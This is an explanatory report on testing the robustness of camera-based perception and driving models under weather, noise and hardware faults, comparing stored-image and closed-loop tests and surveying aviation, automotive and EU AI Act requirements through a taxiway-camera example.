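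Such footage can also be used to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 2,000 random stretches of taxiing contain 12 kinds of scene that appear only once, about one further stretch in 170 will show something new. The makers can add each new kind to their tests or exclude it from the domain, and then film again. Like the 3/n bound, the estimate applies only to the places and seasons in which they filmed. If they film only from May to September, for example, it will not account for de-icing steam.

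## From model errors to system failures

A detector that passes every test will still make mistakes, and safety depends on how the rest of the machine handles them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens. It can cause an error, meaning a wrong value, such as a missing bounding box. The error can in turn cause a failure, the loss of an intended behaviour, such as an alert that never sounds. Recall and accuracy measure errors, so anyone who uses them in a safety argument assumes that a model with fewer errors will cause fewer failures.

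### Errors that vanish and errors that build up

Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second from the taxiway camera and passes its boxes to a tracker, a program that links boxes from frame to frame and predicts where each vehicle will appear next. The tracker keeps a vehicle on its list for five frames after the last box. If the detector misses a van in one frame, the tracker uses its predicted position and the miss does no harm. If the detector misses the van in ten consecutive frames, the van drops off the list for half a second, while the aircraft covers 5 metres. Recall over 100 frames is 0.90 whether the ten misses are scattered or consecutive.

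Trackers can also turn misses into delays. To suppress false boxes, the makers might require a box in three consecutive frames before the tracker reports a new vehicle. If misses are independent, the report takes 3.7 frames on average at a recall of 0.9, but 14 frames at a recall of 0.5. The lower recall delays the alert by about a second, or 10 metres of taxiing. That delay is acceptable if the van is 300 metres away, but not if it is 20 metres away.

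Steering errors can accumulate because each command changes the position from which the camera takes the next image. For example, two models might each steer a car at 10 metres per second and issue ten commands a second. One alternates between pointing the car 5 degrees too far left and 5 degrees too far right, so each command moves the car 9 centimetres sideways and the next moves it back. The other always points the car half a degree too far left. If nothing corrects this drift, the car is more than a metre off course after 12 seconds. Only the drifting model leaves the lane, even though its average absolute error on stored images is a tenth of the alternating model's.

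Drifting also puts the car in positions that are rare in the training images, since human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane. The model's errors may then grow and push the car further from the middle.

In a test on stored images, the next image is the same regardless of the model's output. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle according to the model's command and renders the next image from the new position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests on stored data can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that tests on stored data also often penalise valid alternatives, for instance when a model waits at a gap that the human driver took.

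The taxiway camera doesn't steer the aircraft, so its makers can test almost everything that happens before an alert by playing recorded video in order through the detector, the tracker and the alert logic. The recording stops being realistic only once the pilots would have braked. Developers of a lane-keeping system can't rely on recorded video in this way, because the system's steering changes what the camera sees next.

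### PerturbationDrive

PerturbationDrive, the open tool for which three assessors set the severity limits, can run both kinds of test on driver-assistance systems. Leonhard and colleagues describe its three components in their 2026 paper.

The perturbation library contains 38 effects for single images, in common categories such as noise, blur and weather. It also has moving effects, including raindrops that slide across the lens from frame to frame. A third group uses a method called Grad-CAM to estimate how much each region of the image contributed to the model's output, then alters only the most influential regions. For comparison, testers can also alter the least influential regions or random ones.

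The simulator adapter connects the library to a driving simulator. It intercepts each camera frame, alters it and passes it to the driving model. Adapters exist for the Udacity simulator, CARLA and the Donkey Car simulator, which imitates a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. The adapter also generates roads from a list of angles, so testers can combine a new road with a new perturbation.

The benchmarking controller runs the tests. On stored images, it compares the model's answers with the correct answers or with the model's answers on the unaltered images. In a simulator, it records the frames, commands and vehicle positions, and detects failures such as collisions and lane departures. It also saves the settings and random seeds so that engineers can replay a failure.

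The tool has to keep up with the simulation, which at 30 frames per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds to alter each frame. If the tool takes longer, the model steers by outdated images, and the delay may cause a crash that has nothing to do with the model's robustness. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, timed the effects on an Apple M1 processor. Most took less than 10 milliseconds, but zoom blur took 95.6, so they left it out.

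They used images of only 240 by 320 pixels and assumed that the driving model needs almost no time. A full high-definition image has 27 times as many pixels. If processing time grows in proportion, an effect that takes 5 milliseconds on the small image would take 135 milliseconds on the large one. Testers with larger images need faster hardware or a simulator that waits for each altered frame.

### Stepwise and evolutionary search

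PerturbationDrive can choose closed-loop tests in two ways. The stepwise method, which Leonhard and colleagues call greedy, starts each perturbation at the lowest of five severity levels. The controller raises the level each time the car completes the road and moves on to the next perturbation when the car fails. This saves many simulator runs, but it never tests the levels above the first failure, so it can't detect a car that fails at level 2 but completes the road at level 3.

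The evolutionary method searches over roads and perturbations together, using the open framework OpenSBT. Four numbers describe each test: the number of turns, the average curvature of the road, the type of perturbation and its severity. The program runs and scores an initial population of 75 tests. It then makes new tests by recombining and slightly changing the best ones, and repeats this for 50 generations, for a total of 75 × 50 = 3,750 tests. The paper gives the total as "up to 7,500" without explaining the factor of two. At 30 simulated seconds per test, the search would take 31 hours of simulated driving for 3,750 tests and over 62 hours for 7,500.

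An evolutionary search works best when similar numbers represent similar tests, but perturbation types have no natural order. The developers therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how badly they affected one driving model, DAVE-2, in 2,450 test scenarios. Another model may have different weaknesses, in which case the ranking would give the search little guidance.

The search favours tests in which the car strays far from the lane centre, both on average and at its worst. According to the paper, it also maximises the time to failure, so it favours tests in which the car fails late. A tester looking for the most severe failures would normally want early ones. Leonhard and colleagues report no results from the search, so it is unclear whether it finds more failures than random selection would.

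### What the 2025 benchmark found

Lambertenghi and colleagues had already used PerturbationDrive for a large comparison. They found 38 types of perturbation in the research literature and kept 32. Besides zoom blur, they dropped shearing, rotation, reflection and two methods based on generative models, mainly because the resulting images were often not valid driving scenes.

They applied the 32 types to two systems. SegFormer, a segmentation model, labelled the pixels of rendered street scenes. Its score is the IoU between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes. DAVE-2, a small network that turns a road image into steering and throttle commands, drove ten roads at five severity levels in both the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. Each simulator had its own trained version of DAVE-2. These are some of the averages over the five levels:

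| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

The segmentation and driving scores in the table come from different models with different tasks and images, so the table doesn't show how well a test on stored images predicts a closed-loop result. It also doesn't show that impulse noise ruins a model's output without harming the driving, or that snow does the reverse. DAVE-2 may tolerate impulse noise better than SegFormer does.

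The gap between the simulators is also hard to explain. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the likely cause is how the cars move, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car does not. A difference in robustness between the two versions of DAVE-2 could also explain the gap. Testers could check this by training one model on images from both simulators and running it in each.

A system's success rate can miss problems in how it drives. Under Poisson noise, the car in the Udacity simulator completed all 50 runs, but it took 50 seconds on average instead of 97. It apparently drove almost twice as fast, and its side-to-side jitter more than tripled.

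The researchers then retrained both models on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. DAVE-2 drove new roads in the Udacity simulator.

| Condition | IoU before | IoU after | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | not tested | not tested | 35% | 78% |

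Both models improved in every kind of weather tested. However, the failure counts imply only 14 runs per condition, so the driving model's gain in clear weather was from 9 completed roads to 11, which could be chance. In fog, the number rose from 2 to 8. The largest improvement the paper reports is from 5% to 85%, under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the paper lists seven failures in that condition before retraining.

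The retraining also gave both models new scenes to learn from, which may explain some of the benefit. Retraining a second copy of each model on the same scenes without perturbations would have separated this effect from that of the perturbations. The driving also became less smooth, with jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

### The same model, tested both ways

To find out whether errors on stored images predict failures, researchers have to test the same model both on stored images and in a closed loop. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues did this with three public steering models in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). They generated 90 driving scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the stored-image test, they compared each model's steering angles with the correct ones and accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees. In the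 closed-loop test, each model drove, and they accepted a departure of up to about a metre from the lane centre.

| Steering model | Passed both | Failed both | Passed only on stored images | Passed only in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In almost all of these scenarios, the model passed on stored images but failed in closed loop. Across the three models, 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed on stored images also failed in closed loop, but so did 150 of the 194 that passed (77%). The failure rate over all scenarios was barely higher, at 83%, so a pass on stored images was almost worthless as evidence that the model would pass in closed loop. In one scenario, the model's error stayed below 1 degree in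 every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

The counts depend on the thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues chose a limit of 2.5 degrees because a car that travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds in a direction 2.5 degrees off course ends up about a metre out of place. If the front wheels were off by 2.5 degrees for the same time, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres would end up about 4 metres out of place, so a stricter limit would also be defensible. The researchers report that halving the limit changes the counts but not their conclusion.

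They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the test that needs fewer resources would be enough. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed between models.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute this result. They repeated an earlier version of the experiment and raised two main objections to its comparison. The correct steering angles came from an autopilot that followed its own path, so they did not correspond to the images the model received while driving. Averaging over a whole drive can also hide a brief large error. A model that is off by 1 degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last 3 has an average error of only 1.45 degrees.

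Stocco and colleagues therefore measured the error only on the images just before each failure. They matched each image with the most similar training image and used that image's steering angle as the correct answer. Large errors and failures now mostly coincided, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

The two results are compatible. Model errors cause the failures and appear in the images just before a failure, but testers can identify those images only after letting the model drive. The method of Stocco and colleagues is therefore good for explaining failures, but a developer who has only a stored dataset still can't predict them reliably.

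Once a closed-loop test has found failures, engineers can save the inputs and reuse them. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a driving system's planning software, which decides where the car should go. Replaying reconstructed inputs to that software alone reproduced all 658 collisions from the full simulations and took 44–78% less time. The same approach could work for a perception model, but only as a check on known failures, because a retrained model would steer differently and the car might never reach the positions in the saved images.

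Comparisons between driving models also give mixed results. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on stored data and in closed loop. AD-MLP had the largest error on stored data and also drove worst in closed loop. VAD had the smallest error, but UniAD drove best, successfully completing 47% of its routes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for larger sets of models. Among seven models, the average distance between the predicted and the human path predicted closed-loop results poorly. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its table give −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect match. A stored-data score that accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress predicted closed-loop results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 among eight models. The scores came from different papers,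 so some models may have had different settings in the two tests.

A closed-loop score isn't a pure measure of safety either. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models on stored data but came fifth on the closed-loop benchmark, partly because that benchmark penalises slow driving. A team that wants to know how often a car hits something should count collisions rather than rely on an overall driving score.

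### Injecting faults into cameras and networks

Rain and fog can disrupt perception, but so can a fault in the camera or computer. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault and observe whether the system detects it, tolerates it or fails.

The open toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has 41 camera fault routines, each with four severity levels. It can apply a fault in bursts of consecutive frames, which matters for any system with a tracker, and it labels every faulty frame. The researchers show how the faults change the images but haven't yet measured their effect on a model. They also mention CarFASE, an open tool that injects brightness and noise faults while the driving software OpenPilot controls a car in CARLA.

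*A novel verification tool suite for industrial robotic systems evaluation results* (Erdoğmuş and Yayan, 2026) reports factory results for CamFITool, an open fault injector for robot cameras. Erdoğmuş and Yayan used it to test software that checks photographs of bus bodies for missing parts, injecting nine kinds of fault into 293 stored photographs. The software had counted 2,381 parts as visible in the original photographs.

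| Fault | Average change in the number of visible parts |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +4.75% |
| Poisson noise | +4.71% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +4.38% |
| Motion blur | −0.01% |
| Erosion (shrinks bright areas) | −3.16% |
| Gradient (keeps only edges) | −4.24% |

Noise and the gradient fault changed the count by similar amounts but would have very different consequences. The software orders another inspection if too many parts are missing, so the gradient fault, which removes parts from the count, would cause unnecessary inspections. Noise adds about 110 parts to the count, so an incomplete bus could stay on the production line. The real effect of a noisy camera may be larger, because six of the seven tests for each fault altered only 10% or 30% of the photographs.

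Faults in a computer's memory can also change the network's parameters, or weights. Radiation or ageing can flip a bit from 0 to 1. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the highest exponent bit increases it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the output.

In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) injected faults into the weights of YOLOP, a network that detects vehicles and marks lane lines and drivable road. Damage to a whole row of weights, or damage that spreads like cracks in glass, was much worse than damage at a single point. Lane lines were affected most, and the confidence scores for detected objects were affected less. Munir ran 385 random trials of each pattern, which is enough to estimate a failure rate to within five percentage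 points but not to find rare failures. Munir leaves closed-loop tests to future work, so it is unclear how often the distorted lane lines would make a car leave its lane.

Late images are another fault that only matters in a moving system. If an image arrives a tenth of a second late, a system moving at 10 metres per second has already travelled a metre since the image was due. *FaultGene* (2026) tests such delays in closed loop, along with dropped frames, misaligned sensors and bit flips in the processors.

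### How far to trust a simulator

A closed-loop test in a simulator depends on how well the simulator imitates both the camera image and the vehicle's motion. Ul Haq and colleagues checked the images by matching simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering. For the steering models Autumn and Komanda, in about 96% of pairs, the average steering error on the simulated images was within 2.5 degrees of the error on the real ones. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66% of pairs, and in the rest its errors were always larger on the simulated images. A simulator can therefore be adequate for one model and misleading for another. Stocco and colleagues reduced the difference by using a neural network to make simulated images look more like real ones.

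To check whether failures carry over to a real machine, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, used a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. They searched for patches of noise that covered less than 10% of the image and changed the steering as much as possible across 51 typical images. They then ran 600 of these perturbations in the robot simulator Gazebo and tried 60 of them on the real rover. Half of the 60 had made the simulated rover leave the track. Each perturbation had two simulated runs and one real one, which gives 120 comparisons:

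| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of comparisons where the simulated rover failed, and in 47% of those where the simulated rover stayed on the track. As with stored images, a failure in simulation was therefore much more informative than a pass.

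The simulator caught 67% of the real failures, but that figure partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. In a typical search, about 70% of the perturbations made the simulated rover fail, but only half of those in this sample did. With the typical mix, the simulator would have caught about 82% of the real failures. The real track also had tighter turns and shorter straights than the simulated one, so some of the missed failures may be due to the harder track rather than faults in the simulator. Running both rovers on the same layout would show whether they are.

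The makers of the taxiway camera can run a similar check before they rely on a simulator. They could film a van from a taxiing aircraft in clear air and in mist, recreate the approaches in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the alert sounds. If it sounds 230 metres from the van in the simulator but only 180 metres from the real one, they should subtract at least 50 metres from their simulated alert distances and film more approaches to find out how much the difference varies.

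## What regulators and standards ask for

Before airlines can install the taxiway camera, an aviation authority has to accept its makers' evidence, including their fog sweeps, simulated alert distances and footage of real mist. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs and equipment in Europe, has published detailed guidance on such evidence. Neither EASA's guidance nor any of the other main documents sets a recall that a detector must reach in fog, and few of them are law:

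| Document | What it is | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | In force, but the duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European aviation rules | Comment period over |
| EASA concept paper | A regulator's guidance | Not binding in itself |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary aviation standard | Draft |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary documents for road vehicles | Published |
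| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary documents on neural networks | Two parts published, a third drafted |
| MLEAP | Research advice | Finished in 2024 |

### Why aviation software standards fit badly

DO-178C calls for engineers to trace every requirement to code and to show that their tests ran all of that code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that neither check works for a neural network, because its weights don't correspond to requirements and a single test can exercise the whole network.

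Training introduces errors unrelated to the code. A detector with flawless code can still miss buses in rain if its training footage contains none. DO-178C remains suitable for the ordinary software around the network, such as the part that turns a bounding box into an alert.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA asks for learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to new data and be sufficiently robust.

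Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the aircraft to its components, and tests run up the right side, from the components back to the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. For the taxiway camera, the steps would be these:

1. Derive the detector's requirements from those of the whole system, and define its operational design domain.
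2. Collect and label footage, check that it represents the domain, and set part of it aside for testing.
3. Choose a network and train it.
4. Test the trained model on the footage set aside, including its stability and robustness.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Repeat the tests on the converted model.
7. Have the data and the training checked independently, then test the detector as part of the complete system.

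EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, calls the independent check "a final gate" in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

A failure in step 4 can send developers back to the data or the training, and EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set. If they retrain the detector because it missed vans in certain fog pictures, a better score on those pictures is no longer independent evidence, so they need new pictures to test it again.

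### EASA's robustness objectives

EASA sets out its expectations as numbered objectives in a concept paper. These are the ones in the second issue, from March 2024, that bear most directly on robustness:

| Objective | What the developer should do | Example for the taxiway camera |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the training | Retrain with other random seeds and a few wrong labels, then compare recall |
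| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole domain | Add sensor noise to images from every part of the domain |
| LM-13 | Verify its robustness in adverse conditions | Test in mist, outside the domain and on adversarial cases |
| LM-14 | Check the predicted limits on generalization | Compare recall on the test footage with the prediction |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again after conversion | Repeat the noise and mist tests on the aircraft's computer |
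| DM-08 | Confirm that the domain and the data sets are appropriate | Look for airports or weather missing from the footage |

Stability here concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, and robustness concerns difficult conditions such as snow and fog. For stability, EASA expects tests to cover ordinary cases as well as edge and corner cases. An edge case is rare in one respect, such as visibility close to the limit, while a corner case is rare in several at once, such as the same visibility with standing water and a smeared lens. A test that varies only the fog in otherwise ordinary conditions would therefore miss corner cases.

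EASA also defines adversarial cases broadly, as cases that don't follow from the requirements but might affect the model's behaviour. A bus with a bold advertisement could count, even though nobody designed the advertisement to deceive a detector. The agency calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, which is consistent with the small networks and single images that researchers have verified.

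Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA doesn't specify tools or processes for meeting the concept paper's objectives. The makers could use NRTK for the noise and mist tests and an attack library for some of the adversarial ones, but they would have to justify the severity levels, the number of images and the minimum score themselves.

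EASA's limits on machine learning also depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Aviation engineers assign each item a design assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only at levels C, D and E. A camera system that only alerts the pilots is therefore more likely to qualify than one that steers the aircraft.

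EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance, which covered Levels 1 and 2, to Level 3. The taxiway camera is at Level 1, where the system assists and people decide. At Level 2 the system acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention.

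According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the new issue's opening chapters, a system shown to make operations safer could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could matter to the makers because pilots already taxi without the camera, so even an imperfect detector might prevent some collisions. The makers would have to show that relying on it doesn't make pilots look out of the window less.

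### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They tried methods on transcripts of air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and a collision-avoidance system for drones.

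The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) distinguishes changes to an image at five levels. For the taxiway camera, examples might be:

- pixel: noise from the sensor
- domain: mist, or an unfamiliar airport
- object: a type of vehicle missing from the training footage
- scene: a familiar van in an unusual place, such as on the grass
- scenario: a van that disappears behind a parked aircraft and comes out in front of the nose

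Most of the perturbation tools described above work at the first two levels. A detector could pass every noise and fog test and still fail on an unfamiliar vehicle, so its makers need new footage, edited images or simulation to test the other three levels.

The MLEAP project examined empirical, statistical and formal methods for robustness, and found no universal method for assessing whether a data set is complete and representative. It drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence the answer, but none of the tools it tried could isolate even a few of them. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP* that the results need rigorous expert analysis. They also found that some mathematical measures meant to predict generalization correlate negatively with it, so a developer who relied on one for LM-14 might choose the worse of two detectors.

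### The proposed European rules

The concept paper can affect an aircraft project before any new rule exists, because EASA can attach special conditions to the project's certification. *EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes the agency's wider plan for moving from such guidance to rules.

On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal's scope as Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning. Level 3 systems and symbolic AI are outside the scope. The taxiway camera would be covered, because its detector learns from labelled footage and the pilots make the decisions.

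Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and aerodromes. Until EASA completes both steps, each maker has to agree with the agency on the evidence for its own project.

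### ED-324 and the American approach

Aviation authorities rarely write all the technical detail themselves. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It follows a W-shaped process like EASA's, and the existing software and hardware standards still apply to the final implementation.

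EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026, about half a year later than Bezzecchi and colleagues expected. Three supporting reports, one of them on use cases, should follow by mid-2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, since the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

The FAA works from individual projects towards general rules. In one early case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. An error would have minor consequences, so the function was at assurance level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an "issue paper", the FAA's usual instrument for new technical questions. The network still had to meet the normal level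 of assurance.

The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the model they install. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the deployed model: precision, behaviour inside and outside its domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. Perturbation tests measure sensitivity directly. For example, the makers of the taxiway camera might require that recall fall by no more than 0.05 when visibility drops from 2,000 to 1,200 metres.

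The FAA's objection is reasonable, because careful training records don't show that a detector works in mist. But test images cover only part of the domain, and the records can reveal problems the tests would miss, such as footage from the same afternoon in both the training and test sets. A developer who wants approval in both the US and Europe should plan to produce both training records and test results.

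### Road vehicles

The road safety standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera, while ISO 21448 deals with harm that can occur when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed, but its network may still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 calls the weakness in the design a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, here the low sun, a triggering condition.

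ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. In perturbation testing, a search over glare, rain and blur may reveal a new triggering condition, a sweep shows how strong that condition must be to cause errors, and repeating the sweep shows whether a design change helped. Software can apply only the effects that somebody has programmed, so developers also need long drives on real roads to find other hazards.

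The standard leaves the acceptable risk for developers to define and justify, and a test threshold can then follow from it. Suppose a carmaker accepts one collision per 10 million driving hours caused by a camera that misses a pedestrian. The car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, and raindrops cover the lens for 2% of the driving time, so the two coincide about twice in a million hours. If the carmaker allots half of the accepted risk to raindrops, and every miss leads to a collision, the highest acceptable miss rate with drops on the lens is

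(0.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.025

or one pedestrian in 40. By the 3/n rule, 120 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure. If drops actually cover the lens for 10% of the time, the limit falls to one in 200 and the carmaker needs 600 encounters. The threshold is only as good as the estimate of exposure behind it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and data sets to monitoring on the road, and calls for an argument that connects the evidence to the vehicle's safety. In that argument, a fog score would be evidence for one requirement, alongside an explanation of why the simulated fog is a fair substitute for real fog.

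### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a developer can meet part of the robustness requirement through the design of the whole system. Systems that keep learning after release also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

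These duties don't apply yet. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk requirements now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including safety components in road traffic management. They apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. Other new rules took effect on December 2, 2026, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports, but Article 15 was not among them.

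Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, even after those dates. The Act instead amended the laws under which authorities approve them, so that future rules must take the Act's requirements into account. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Developers of other high-risk systems will be able to follow harmonised standards, and authorities will presume that those who do so meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing these standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

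ISO/IEC 24029 is a likely source of methods for those standards. Part 1 is an overview that divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from an unperturbed reference, as in a fog sweep. Formal methods prove a property, as Marabou did for the Airbus classifier. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example when pilots try the taxiway camera in real mist and assess its alerts. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, and the draft of Part 3 focuses on thresholds and statistical evaluation.

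Tamponi and colleagues note that the series covers only neural networks. The series can still help developers choose a method and document the choice. Part 1 is a technical report, which contains no requirements, so nobody can claim that a system complies with it.

### One test result in an assurance case

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "the taxiway camera is acceptably safe as an aid to pilots at these 20 airports". Developers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this approach to machine learning, and UL 4600, an American standard, applies it to autonomous products. Bezzecchi and colleagues list both among the influences on ED-324.

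Suppose the detector did worse in real mist than in the simulation, and the makers have raised their visibility limit to 1,200 metres. They test it there, and this is the entry in their case, with invented numbers:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Recall of at least 0.80 in mist, down to 1,200 metres' visibility |
| Test condition | 500 approaches to different vehicles in real mist at that visibility, at 6 of the 20 airports, with one randomly chosen frame from each |
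| Acceptance threshold | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.80 |
| Result | 430 vehicles found: recall 0.86, interval 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Remaining risk | Vehicles missed in many consecutive frames; the 14 other airports |

The makers set the threshold before filming, so they can't lower it to suit the result. With 500 vehicles, the detector must find at least 417 to pass. A detector that found exactly 400, a recall of 0.80, would fail because its true recall could easily be lower.

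The makers also need to justify the recall of 0.80. The tracker needs boxes in three consecutive frames to raise an alert, which takes 4.8 frames on average at that recall if misses are independent. At ten frames a second, this is about half a second, in which the aircraft covers 5 metres. The makers can show that the crew still has room to stop after that delay.

Since the detector may miss some vehicles in every frame, the makers also run the complete system on all 500 approaches, and the alert sounds in time on every one. By the 3/n rule, the system misses fewer than 0.6% of vehicles in mist. If mist makes up 5% of the taxiing, it could still contribute

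0.05 × 0.006 = 0.0003

or three missed vehicles per 10,000 encounters, three times the makers' target for all conditions together. To limit mist to half of the target, they would need 3,000 approaches without a miss.

They could also argue that other safeguards cover the difference, such as the pilots' own eyes or the airport's surveillance system, but each needs its own evidence. The pilots are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because mist that hides a van from the camera also hides it from them.

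The missing footage from the 14 airports is a separate gap. The makers can film at some of them, show that their taxiways and vehicles are similar to those at the filmed airports, or leave them out of the first approval. An authority can assess any of these options, but only if the entry mentions the gap.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case justification

Regulators could avoid much of this argument by prescribing a minimum score. Tamponi and colleagues don't go that far, but they propose separate standards for each field, with lists of relevant perturbations, guidance on thresholds and a regularly updated collection of good practice. They warn that general requirements leave developers too much room for arbitrary choices and could lead to superficial compliance. The European Commission's researchers want a small number of general requirements that are also clear enough to apply to specific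 cases, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

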